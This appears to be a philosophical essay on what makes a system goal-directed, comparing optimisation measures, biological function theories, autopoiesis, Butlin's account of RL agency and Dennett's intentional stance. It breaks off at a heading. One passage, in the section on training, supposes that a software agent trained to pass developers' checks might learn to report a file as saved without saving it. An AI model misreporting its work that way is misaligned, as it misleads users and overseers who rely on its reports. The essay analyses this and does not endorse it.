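bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

Suppose an anteater's tongue could end up in any of 1,024 equally likely places, and only one of them has ants. If we rank that place first and the tongue ends up there, the outcome is in the top 1/1,024 of possibilities. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves that fraction, so 20 bits is enough to hit about one outcome in a million.

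If we rank the same places in reverse, with the ants last, all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as the one that happened, so the fraction is 1 and the score is 0 bits. A ranking that puts the ants 256th gives 2 bits. The tongue does the same thing under each ranking. The number of bits also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If there are only two, "ants" and "no ants", and we treat them as equally likely, the same success is worth 1 bit.

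Once someone has fixed the outcomes, their weights and the ranking, the score is as objective as a length in metres. But the ranking has taken the place of the goal. Yudkowsky leaves wanting out of the description and keeps an order of preference, which he calls "implicit or explicit", and someone or something has to supply that order.

Yudkowsky argues that we infer a system's goal. An observer uses some of the evidence to work out what the system prefers, then uses those preferences to predict what it will do next. If this doesn't improve the predictions, there was no point in treating the system as an optimiser. For example, someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. After a billiards shot, by contrast, an observer usually has to follow the balls all the way to know where they will stop.

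This rules out rankings invented after the event, which matters because any behaviour fits some ranking. It does not rule out the ball in the bowl. Anyone can predict that the ball will stop at the bottom without following its path, just as they can predict that Deep Blue will win. How easy a system is to predict also depends on who is predicting it. A being that could calculate Deep Blue's every move from its circuits would gain nothing by thinking about what the machine prefers, though the machine itself would be no different.

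### Basins

In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system without using a ranking. It is a system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A growing tree is an example, but a satellite in orbit is not, because a push moves it into a different orbit, where it stays.

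Requiring that the system recover from disturbances helps Flint's definition handle a counterexample from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water inside the bottle, which is a tiny part of the space the water could occupy, but few people would say that the cap optimises anything. The capped bottle does not meet Flint's definition, because water that leaks out does not return. The ball does meet it, which Flint accepts, though he notes that the ball can recover from only a few kinds of disturbance.

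An anteater's death is a more troubling case, because an anteater ends up dead wherever it starts and whatever happens to it on the way. No other outcome has such a broad basin or is so robust, but being dead is not the anteater's goal. Flint's definition can exclude death only by requiring the target to be small. *Optimization* opens with the biologist Richard Dawkins's remark that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. So if we count arrangements of the animal's atoms, death is too large a target to qualify.

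So whether a process squeezes the future depends on which variables we count. If we count only the ball's position, many starting states lead to one final state. But friction has turned the ball's motion into heat, which has spread through the molecules of the bowl and the air. If we count those molecules too, there are as many final states as starting states, because the basic laws of motion do not take two different states to the same one. The same applies to the anteater and everything around it. Yudkowsky touches on this when he says that a mind has to give off waste heat. Every process that squeezes some variables lets others spread, and someone has to say which variables matter.

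Whether a river flows toward a small target depends on what we count. If we count heights, the target is small, because water from all over the hills ends up at sea level. But the sea has far more places where the water could be than the valley it came from, so by that count the target is bigger than the basin.

Flint also treats the thing that acts and the things it acts on as one system. The anteater, the mound and the ants together do tend towards a state in which the anteater has eaten, but we cannot tell from this whose goal that state is. The ants are as much a part of the system as the anteater, and they gain nothing from reaching that state.

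### Fields

In *Upper-Directed Systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that the direction in apparently goal-directed systems comes from outside the thing that moves. In all such systems, he says, something moves within a larger structure, often called a field in his work, which guides it in a general way without fixing each step. A bacterium swimming towards food, for example, is inside a cloud of chemicals that gets stronger towards the source. The field explains persistence, because a bacterium that tumbles off course is still inside the cloud and can find its way again. It also explains plasticity, because another bacterium can find the same source from the other side.

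This account explains the case of the dead colony well. If the smell of ants lingers around the mound, the anteater is in the same field as before, and the field guides it to the mound even though there is nothing to eat. The account explains less well why an anteater sets out across the grassland before it has smelled anything. McShea can say that the anteater's wants act as a larger structure within its brain and guide its movements in much the same way. That may be right, but a person could not measure such a field by walking round the mound with an instrument.

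Fields can also be harder to find in machines. The air in the room surrounds the thermostat but does not set the target of 20 °C, so the field has to include the dial and perhaps the person who set it. The software agent does not move through space, so its "field" would have to be something like the instruction and the layout of the computer's folders. The river has an obvious field, the slope of the land under gravity. *Teleology* cites McShea among those who have developed the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and on that view the river may have a small amount of it.

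### What someone has to choose

| Definition | Choices left to the person applying it | Is the river directed towards the sea? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Which final condition is the goal, and what counts as a signal from it | No, unless the slope of the land counts as a signal |
| Plasticity and persistence | Which outcome to test, which disturbances to try, and how many the system must overcome | Yes |
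| Nagel's independence condition | Which variables describe the system, and which of them must be independent | Depends on the reading |
| Yudkowsky's bits | Which outcomes are possible, how to weight them, and how to rank them | Yes, if reaching the sea ranks high |
| Flint's basins | Where the system ends, what counts as a small target, and how long to wait | Yes for heights, probably not for places |
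| McShea's fields | What counts as the surrounding structure, and how loosely it must guide | Yes, perhaps to a small degree |

Some of these choices are harmless, like choosing whether to measure a train's speed from the track or from a seat on the train. Others can conflict with how the system behaves. Suppose someone thinks the anteater's goal is to make a hole in the mound's wall. This usually fits the animal's behaviour as well as "eating ants" does, because the two happen together. But if the mound is already broken open, the anteater will eat without making a hole. That is evidence against the choice of goal, whoever made it.

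Tests like this can rule out many candidate goals, but however many we run, more than one candidate will remain. "Eating ants", "having a full stomach" and "being alive next week" all fit the result of the open mound test. An experimenter could separate the first two by offering the anteater some other food, but other descriptions would still fit. Nor can we learn from these tests why a state that the anteater reliably reaches should be a goal when a state that the ball reliably reaches is not.

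Bedau thinks that behavior must also involve value to be directed at a goal. He imagines an animal with an organ that works like a ball in a bowl and helps it keep its balance. The ball rolls just as it would in a bowl on a kitchen table, but its rolling has a function and contributes to a goal, because balance is good for the animal. He argues that the complexity of the system around the ball doesn't explain the difference, since a solar system can be as complicated as you like, and contain parts that keep returning to equilibrium, without having any goals.

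Something can be "good for the animal" in Bedau's sense without anyone approving of it, and even without the animal having feelings about it. Water is good for a plant, which presumably has no attitudes to anything. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to keep going, but he denies that the water is good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. This separates the anteater and the plant from the ball and the river, as most people would. But it assumes the distinction it was meant to explain, unless some further fact about plants makes it true that they can be better or worse off. Bedau says that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools do not would take a theory of value, which he does not offer.

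## Do natural selection or self-maintenance give organisms goals of their own?

Some philosophers try to explain how a plant differs from a whirlpool by its ancestry, and others by how it maintains itself. Both groups want a standard of good and bad that belongs to the plant itself, so that a drought would be bad for it even if nobody had ever cared about plants.

The historical theories go back to the philosopher Larry Wright. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) report Wright's view that "the function of X is Z" means two things.

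1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Anteaters have long, sticky tongues because such tongues bring in ants, and bringing in ants is a result of having them. Nobody has to value anything for this to be true. But the definition also covers things that are not for anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) repeats a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak meets both conditions, but poisoning people is not its function.

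Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced Wright's loose "because" with natural selection. On their theory, a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to favour earlier examples of the trait. If the anteater's ancestors with longer tongues caught more ants and so left more young, the tongue's function is to bring in ants. Picking up dust is not a function of the tongue, because it did not help any ancestor to breed. The gas leak has no function either, since leaks don't have offspring that inherit their shape.

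The theory also explains how a part can fail. If a burn leaves an anteater's tongue too stiff to use, the tongue still has the function of bringing in ants but can't perform it. Searle held that counting this as failure requires someone who values the result, but a change in people's values could not change which tongues helped anteaters to breed.

A critic can still ask why past success should set a standard for the present. The pebbles on a beach are hard because the soft ones wore away, yet nobody thinks a soft pebble has failed. The theory excludes pebbles because they don't reproduce, but it isn't obvious why reproduction should make past survival a standard for what ought to happen.

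### An anteater without ancestors

Philosophers test Millikan and Neander's historical theory with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of the anteater at the mound. The copy licks the wall, gets nothing and starts to claw. Under the theory, its tongue has no function because the copy has no ancestors. If having a problem depended on such functions, the original anteater would have a problem and the copy beside it would not.

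Butlin accepts a similar result, that a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged from a swamp would not immediately be an agent. It is easier to accept that the replica's parts lack functions than that the replica lacks goals. A theory of functions is partly meant to explain why tongues exist, and the replica's tongue exists only by luck. But if the replica has the original's brain and empty stomach, it is presumably just as hungry, and it is hard to believe that its origin prevents its hunger from being for anything.

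Ordinary new traits raise the same difficulty for the view that functions come from past selection. Some ancestor of the anteater must have been the first with a slightly stickier tongue. The extra stickiness brought it more ants from its first meal, but on this view catching ants was not yet the function of the stickiness, because selection had not yet favoured it. The stickiness gained that function only generations later, though its effect was the same.

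Old traits raise the opposite difficulty. If selection favoured an organ long ago for something it no longer does, the theory implies that the organ still has that function. To avoid this, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith counts only recent selection. Mossio and colleagues reply that this leaves fewer awkward cases but doesn't remove their cause, because a function defined by history need not be connected to what an organ does now. History is usually good evidence of what an organ does now. If tongues like this one caught ants for a million years, this one probably catches them too. But the swamp copy's tongue could also catch ants, without any history.

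### Choosing the capacity

Robert Cummins avoided these difficulties in 1975 by dropping the question of why a part is there. For him, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. An investigator who wants to explain how anteaters catch ants can divide that capacity into simpler ones. The claws open the mound, the tongue reaches in, the saliva makes ants stick to the tongue, and the throat swallows them. The saliva's function is to make ants stick. This analysis works equally well for the swamp copy and for the first sticky tongue. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes this causal role account and the selected effects account as the two that have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s.

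A drawback of this account is that the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. A vet who wanted to explain how anteaters infect one another could say that the saliva's function is to carry germs. Mossio and colleagues object that the account does not provide a way to distinguish an organ's proper function from its irrelevant or harmful effects, and that hurricanes seem to qualify as systems whose parts have functions. Carl Craver, who defends a version of the account, grants that background assumptions from outside the theory determine which capacity is right.

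This need not be a problem for a physiologist, who knows which capacity she is studying. But a capacity that she chooses, like the goal state in Weber's analysis, can't show what the anteater's own goals are.

### A flame that keeps itself alight

Like Cummins, Mossio and colleagues want a part's function to depend on what the part does now, but they don't want an investigator to choose which capacity the function contributes to. They begin with a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. It therefore maintains some of the conditions it needs to exist. They call this kind of circle organisational closure.

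They then define a part T of such a system S as having a function if and only if it meets three conditions.

1. T helps to maintain the organisation of S.
2. The organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T.
3. S produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The anteater's tongue meets all three conditions. It brings in the ants that feed the animal, the animal's body grows the tongue and supplies it with blood, and the heart and claws help keep the animal alive in other ways. The ants don't meet the second condition, because the anteater doesn't make them. Mossio and colleagues would say the ants are useful to the anteater but have no function in it. The swamp copy's tongue was made by accident, but it would come to meet the second condition as the copy's body replaced the tongue's cells. It would therefore gain a function within the animal's lifetime.

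The flame fails the third condition. It contains many chemicals, but they all contribute to one pattern, so none has a distinct role. The same is true of a hurricane. Mossio and colleagues use an imaginary set of molecules that speed up one another's production to show where functions begin. At first, the molecules all do the same thing and have no functions. If some of them start to produce a membrane that keeps raw materials in, the system has two kinds of part that contribute differently, and each kind has a function.

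But this rules out only functions in the flame, not goals. Mossio and colleagues base goals on closure alone. They say that the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states through which it can exist, and that it "must" behave in a certain way because it would otherwise cease to exist. The flame has closure, so it should have the goal of burning, and a draught should be a problem for it. One could require different kinds of part for goals as well, but it is hard to see why adding them would make a draught matter to a system if it didn't matter before.

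Saying that a flame "must" meet certain conditions means only that it would otherwise go out, just as an ice cube must stay cold or it will melt. Unlike the ice cube, the flame helps keep itself going, but that doesn't settle whether continuing is good for it.

Rivers may also have goals by the same reasoning. The philosopher Michael Ruse pointed out that the water cycle keeps itself going too, since water that reaches the sea evaporates and falls again as rain. Mossio and colleagues answer that the cycle has no differentiated parts, but this again rules out only functions, not goals. If the water did have a goal on this account, it would be to keep circulating, and a dam would hardly be a problem because water also evaporates from reservoirs.

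### Mules, mothers and soldier ants

A mother giant anteater carries her pup on her back for months. Carrying the pup uses her energy and does nothing to maintain her. Mossio and colleagues accept that, on their account, reproductive organs have no function in the individual animal. They suggest that the organs have a function in a larger self-maintaining system made up of successive generations, which parents help to maintain and which produces new parents. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) returned to the subject in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

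Sterile animals are a good test of which system matters. A mule has no offspring, but its heart has a function on either theory, because selection favoured the hearts of its horse and donkey ancestors and its own heart keeps it alive. If a locked gate keeps a hungry mule from its hay, the mule seems to have the same problem a hungry horse would. This counts against any view on which the animal's own goal is to reproduce, since the hay wouldn't bring the mule closer to reproducing.

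Soldier ants are a harder case for the view that self-maintenance gives organisms goals. When an anteater breaks the nest wall, soldiers come out and bite, and some die. In most species, soldiers don't breed. A soldier that attacks an anteater is helping to maintain the colony that raised it, not itself. Driving off the anteater might then be the colony's goal, with the soldier as part of the colony, much as a tooth is part of an animal. Closure can exist in the ant, the colony and the line of colonies at the same time, so perhaps each has goals. In that case no observer has to choose between them, but we can't tell from closure alone whose goal a particular bite serves.

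It also doesn't tell us how to describe the goal. An anteater's tongue brings in ants, but ants are also insects and food. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, argues that theories based on selection, causal roles and self-maintenance all face such generality problems, because the same thing can be described more broadly or more narrowly. Winning instead looks for a perspective within the system itself, beginning with mechanisms in cells that monitor how well something is working. If some mechanism in the anteater registers an empty stomach but doesn't distinguish between the insects that fill it, then "food" describes the anteater's goal better than "ants". The anteater itself would then determine which description fits, just as the phoebe's way of life makes dried grass relevant to it.

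### Varela's change of mind

In their 1973 book *De máquinas y seres vivos*, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that what makes something alive is autopoiesis, or self-production. In a living cell, a network of chemical reactions produces components that keep the network running. Some of these components form a membrane, which separates the cell from its surroundings and so allows the reactions to continue.

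Maturana and Varela thought this left no place for purposes. A biologist can explain how a cell works by describing only its components and how they affect one another. An observer introduces purpose by looking at the cell together with its surroundings and describing what it does as being *for* something. On this view, the anteater's body keeps itself going, and an observer adds the idea that the animal is trying to stay alive.

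In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) kept the account of self-production but reversed the conclusion, arguing that organisms have purposes of their own. (Andreas Weber is not the Weber who analysed functions in terms of a goal state.)

1. A cell produces itself, and in doing so makes itself an individual distinct from its surroundings.
2. Its existence is precarious. It has to keep taking in new matter, and it dies if it stops.
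3. Events around it therefore matter to it, because they help or hinder its continued existence.
4. Things in its surroundings take on a meaning for it. Sucrose is only a kind of molecule until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going, which makes it food.

In 1973, Varela could have accepted most of the biology in this argument, but he would have objected to "matter to it" in the third step. His later position differs in the kind of evidence he was willing to use, and it doesn't depend on any new fact about cells.

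That evidence came from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people first know purpose from their own experience of making an effort and wanting to go on living, not from observing it. This experience lets them recognise purpose in other creatures, even in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. Weber and Varela agree that one can describe the circle of reactions and membrane entirely from outside, as most biochemists do, but argue that this description is incomplete because the cell's production of itself also creates a point of view.

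Jonas's argument is convincing about people. A hungry person wants lunch whether or not anyone else describes her that way. This shows that at least one living thing has purposes, but not that she has them because she is alive. Searle would say that she has them because of her brain. The projection argument also gives us reason to distrust the impression that a moving bacterium is struggling. *Living systems*, which compares Maturana's approach with the later one, asks what makes living things so different that describing them should require a language of purpose that is usually inappropriate for the rest of nature.

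The step from cells to animals is also complicated. Weber and Varela say that a many-celled body does not produce itself in the way a cell does, and that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. This account applies to the anteater, but it is unclear what it implies for a tree, which has no nervous system.

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone does not make one condition better than another for an organism, because self-production is all or nothing. A cell with plenty of food and a cell that will starve in an hour are both producing themselves. He therefore added a further requirement, adaptivity, which is the ability to register that one's state is drifting towards the limits of survival and to act before it gets there.

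This helps distinguish an organism from a flame, which does nothing to avoid running out of wax. A hungry anteater sets out for a mound long before it is in danger of starving. The thermostat also acts early, but its existence doesn't depend on whether the room is warm. Only the anteater both has something to lose and acts to avoid losing it. This is a better reason than closure alone to say that the anteater has a goal and the flame does not, and it doesn't require an observer.

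A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is a harder case. It stands to lose its power and acts in time, but it did not build itself and doesn't replace its own parts. Di Paolo would consider this difference important. Someone who thinks that goals require only early action may find it arbitrary. A defender of the 1973 view can still describe the anteater's early start as a response to falling blood sugar, without mentioning what matters to the animal.

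### From the tongue to the anteater

Even a perfect theory of functions might not explain goals. The heart has a function, as Butlin points out, but it is not an agent and has no goals. A function sets a standard for a part of an animal, and a goal sets one for what the whole animal does. Even if an anteater's tongue is for bringing in ants, it doesn't follow that the anteater is trying to get them.

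Natural selection might give an animal goals through the parts that steer its behaviour. Selection presumably favoured hunger because it made animals look for food. If the function of that search is to find food, then food is the animal's goal in a fairly natural sense. But the same argument would give a seedling the goal of reaching light, since it has parts that bend its stem towards light. Some people will welcome this conclusion, and others will see the bending as a function that happens to involve the whole plant rather than a goal.

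Self-maintenance applies to the whole animal from the start, but the goal it supplies is too general. The anteater wants ants now, while staying alive is a goal it would share with every other organism. What an animal wants can also conflict with staying alive. When a hungry rat eats sweet, poisoned bait, it gets what it was after and solves its problem of hunger for a while, but the poison kills it.

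### Training in place of selection

Butlin argues that learning from feedback can play the same role as natural selection. In a population, traits spread or die out depending on how they affect the number of offspring organisms have. In an artificial neural network, training preserves or changes the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another, depending on the results they produce. In both cases, a feature exists because of its past effects, so it can have a function.

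Goals require something more, which Butlin explains by comparing two programs. AlexNet sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it guessed each image's category and then received the correct answer. Its guesses had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games, where each move affects what appears on the screen next. Its only feedback was the change in its score, and nobody gave it the correct move.

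To do well, DQN had to learn that a move which earns nothing now can make later points possible. It adjusted its estimate of a move's value by an amount proportional to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the current estimate for making move a in state s, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the state that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

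Suppose a program of this kind controls a toy anteater facing a wall one layer thick. Clawing opens the wall and gives a reward of 0. Licking at the open wall gives a reward of 10 and ends the meal. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program moves each estimate by half of the amount above. On the first attempt, the estimate for clawing stays at 0 and the estimate for licking rises to 5. On the second attempt, the amount for clawing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program has begun to favour clawing because it leads to licking, even though clawing itself has never been rewarded.

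Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. He counts a system as an agent with goals if it has learned to respond to its inputs in a way that is sensitive to how its actions affect later feedback. DQN qualifies, but AlexNet does not. Neither does the thermostat, which has learned nothing, nor a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* goes further and says that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

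Oddly, on this view, if an anteater clawed at walls by instinct alone, without having learned anything, the clawing would have a function but would not be an action in pursuit of a goal. Butlin has not worked through the biological cases, but says it would count in favour of his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not. He also says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

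On Butlin's view, whether a system has goals still sometimes depends on its history. One could record DQN's moves and train a second program to copy them, giving it the correct move each time. The two programs might then play identically, but on this view only DQN would have goals. This case resembles the swamp anteater, except that engineers could build it. Anyone who thinks the swamp anteater has a problem at the wall should probably also doubt that only DQN has goals.

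Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. But developers now also train software agents by rewarding them for completing multi-step tasks, so on Butlin's view the agent with the unfiled report could have a goal of its own. That goal would depend on what was rewarded in training, which may not be exactly what the user wants. If the developers' checks had accepted a message saying that a report was in the folder, training might have favoured sending the message over filing the report.

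*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this reliance on training history. The paper is mainly about what the internal states of AI models represent, a question to which Butlin and others have applied the historical approach. It proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict words. The function of a part of the system is whatever that part contributes to the system's work.

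One objection is that engineers mostly do not know what the parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend the parts to do it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which withstands seawater because its minerals form structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea, and this was enough to give the minerals a function. The proposal also suits researchers who study how AI models work inside, because they usually want to know how a part helps or hinders the tasks people now use the model for.

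The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the software agent if it sends the message without filing the report. The part responsible may be doing what it is for, judged by its training history, but it is malfunctioning judged by its deployment, because the user wanted the report in the folder. If the user then decided to use the agent only for writing reports, not filing them, the deployment functions of its parts would change even though the machine had not. The anteater's hunger has no deployment function, because nobody deployed the anteater.

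## Can a goal be a real pattern and still need an observer to see it?

Natural selection, self-maintenance and training are all candidates for what gives a system its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead with why people talk about goals, which they do largely to predict what will happen next. On his view, a goal is a pattern in a system's behaviour that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but finding it requires looking in a particular way.

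### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer has just attacked its queen with a pawn. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways someone in her position could predict the computer's reply.

From the **physical stance**, she would find out the state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate the machine's reply to her move. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the **design stance**, she would ignore the electronics and follow the program's instructions. This would take less work, but still far too much if the program examines millions of positions. From the **intentional stance**, she would treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask what it ought to do. Within a few seconds, she would conclude that it will save its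 queen.

Each shortcut relies on an extra assumption. To use the design stance, she must assume that the computer is working, so the stance is no help if spilled coffee has damaged it. To use the intentional stance, she must also assume that the design is good, and she will be misled if the programmer forgot that pawns can capture queens. The intentional stance also depends on her own ability, because if she plays much worse than the computer, she may foresee only that she will lose.

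All three stances work on the anteater too. A zoologist could trace its nerve signals, or rely on the rule that anteaters claw when their tongues meet hard earth, or reason that it wants ants and the wall is in the way.

In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing counts as an intentional system only relative to somebody's attempts to predict and explain it, which sounds like the outside-observer claim. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to correct that impression. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. On this version, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the stance would predict reliably and in many situations. The anteater meets this condition even with nobody within fifty kilometres, and so does its copy from the swamp, because it would behave in the same way.

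The condition is useful only if some things fail it. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which someone could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that, so it adds no predictive power. The same is true of saying that a river seeks the sea.

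Dennett draws no sharp line between real goals and imaginary ones. He recalls an electrician who explained that lightning "wants" to find the best way to the ground, which was useful to know when protecting a water pump. He also grants the thermostat a few simple beliefs and desires, but points out that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment, so "it wants the room warmer" credits it with too much. Suppose engineers gave it a camera for spotting people who shiver, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without a redesign, and there would be more reason to say that its beliefs and desires were about the warmth of this room.

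Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a reason to attribute goals to animals more readily than to thermostats. A prediction like "it will go after that rabbit somehow" covers many different chases, though each chase, taken singly, can be explained another way. An ordinary thermostat closes the same switch every time, so there is little variety for such a prediction to cover.

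### When a pattern is real

The chess player might find the intentional stance useful only because she is bad at physics. To show that the pattern is in the behaviour and not just in her, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if nothing shorter than a full listing describes it exactly. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

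Dennett illustrates this with printed black bars that disappear under more and more stray dots. A string of digits is easier to calculate with. Suppose a string of 200 digits repeats 01 throughout, except that five of the digits are wrong. It might begin

01010111010101000101…

Listing it takes 200 bits. Alternatively, we can state the rule and then list the exceptions. Say that the rule and the number of exceptions take 30 bits. Each exception needs another 8 bits to give its position, because 2⁸ = 256 is enough to number 200 places. The total is

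30 + (5 × 8) = 70 bits,

so the pattern is real. With 30 wrong digits, the same method takes 270 bits, which is worse than the listing. But there is a better method, which numbers the possible *sets* of 30 places instead of the places themselves. It needs about 118 bits for the exceptions, or 148 in all. The pattern is therefore still real, although someone who knew only the first method would have concluded that it had gone.

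Dennett argues that calling the whole string "Fred" and sending only the name doesn't compress it. The name has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible string needs names as long as the strings. The figure of 30 bits depends on the language we write the rule in. For a short string, the choice of language could determine whether there is a pattern at all, but it matters less as the string gets longer.

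Creatures differ in which patterns they can see. People see the bars in Dennett's example easily, but would probably see nothing if the same data reached them as hexadecimal digits. In a footnote, Dennett cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's remark that an insect-eating bird tracks single insects, while an anteater averages over a whole patch of ants. An anteater may treat ants as a mass rather than as separate animals. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they sense.

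Knowing all the physics does not make these patterns disappear. Dennett's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. If exactly three of a square's eight neighbours are on, it will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. These are the only laws, and nothing is hidden. Yet some arrangement of squares would work as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. Someone could predict what it will do by calculating every square through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out which squares stand for chess moves and then looking for White's best move.

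In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he dials to order 500 shares, but they miss a real pattern if they do not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Martians who calculated each stroke of the anteater's claws would also miss a real pattern if they did not see that a different stroke, or a walk to the next mound, would still have led to ants.

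### Two observers who are both right

The same data can have more than one short description. Suppose two zoologists, Jones and Brown, predict whether an anteater will stay at each of 100 mounds for more than a minute. Jones thinks the anteater is trying to get as many ants as possible, and Brown thinks it mainly wants to avoid soldier ants' bites. Their predictions are equally accurate.

| Result | Mounds |
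|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only Jones right | 10 |
| Only Brown right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

Jones and Brown each predict the anteater's choices correctly 80 times and treat 20 choices as noise, but not the same 20. If nothing shows in advance who will be right when they disagree, neither can improve by copying the other.

In Dennett's own example, Jones and Brown have long predicted the behavior of a woman called Ella with equal success. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs and desires. Both patterns are real, and an observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

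Dennett accepts that, in the last moments, evidence from Ella's brain would favour Brown. But using it means switching to the design stance or the physical stance, and both interpreters had already accepted some errors to avoid doing that. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the difference, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions and the two scales cannot.

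Compression alone does not show that there is no deeper fact. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. If he was right, one interpretation might match the structures in Ella's brain better than the other, even if both predicted her behavior equally well. Dennett rejects this view but accepts that he has not disproved it.

The zoologists might also settle their difference by combining their theories. When they agree, they are right about 70 mounds out of 80, and when they disagree, each is right half the time. Someone who used both theories would therefore know which predictions to trust, and over a long record this benefit would outweigh the disadvantage of having to state two theories instead of one. The better description may be that the anteater likes ants and dislikes bites. That description could also have an equally good rival, so this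 does not refute Dennett, but it suggests that further investigation would resolve some ties.

Dennett also doesn't think that all interpretations are equally good. A theory about Ella is wrong if someone can defend it only by saying that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

### Is this only a useful fiction?

Many readers have suspected Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and does not describe anything real. *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* attributes to him the view that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although people cannot manage without talking about them. If that is his view, he agrees with those who say the anteater has no goal.

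Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points, not lumps of matter. He also defines his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but only the centre of gravity is useful in physics. He thinks people who call centres of gravity real mean roughly that they are useful in this way, and that beliefs can be real in the same sense.

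Dennett also contrasts the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns, but people have got rich only by selling these patterns to others, not by betting on them. If talk of beliefs and desires were just a popular game, its success at prediction would be hard to explain. Dennett doesn't settle whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

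Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system really has a pattern only if a short computer program could translate the system's states into that pattern. This would help rule out Searle's example of a wall whose molecules supposedly run a word processor. A program that matched the molecules' states to the word processor's steps would presumably have to list the matches one by one, making it too long to pass.

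Searle would still ask whether the pattern causes anything, since he held that a real goal must help to produce the behaviour. Dennett answers with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by alters the size of the crowd more than changing its colour does. This is an ordinary test of causes, and its result is best stated in terms of what people believe and want. The anteater passes a similar test, because it will probably leave the mound alone if someone feeds it first. Searle could accept the experiment and say that the cause was a conscious want, which the pattern merely reveals.

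The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a different difficulty in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett's view. If having goals just means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, then saying that the system has goals cannot explain *why* the stance predicts it well. We also have no reason yet to expect the stance to keep working in situations unlike those already observed. For example, a user who had only seen the software agent file reports in folders it had permission to use would have no reason yet to expect the stance to predict what it does on the first day it lacks permission. jbkjr replies that we could require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agrees that we would then need to know more about how the system works inside.

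### Who interprets the interpreter?

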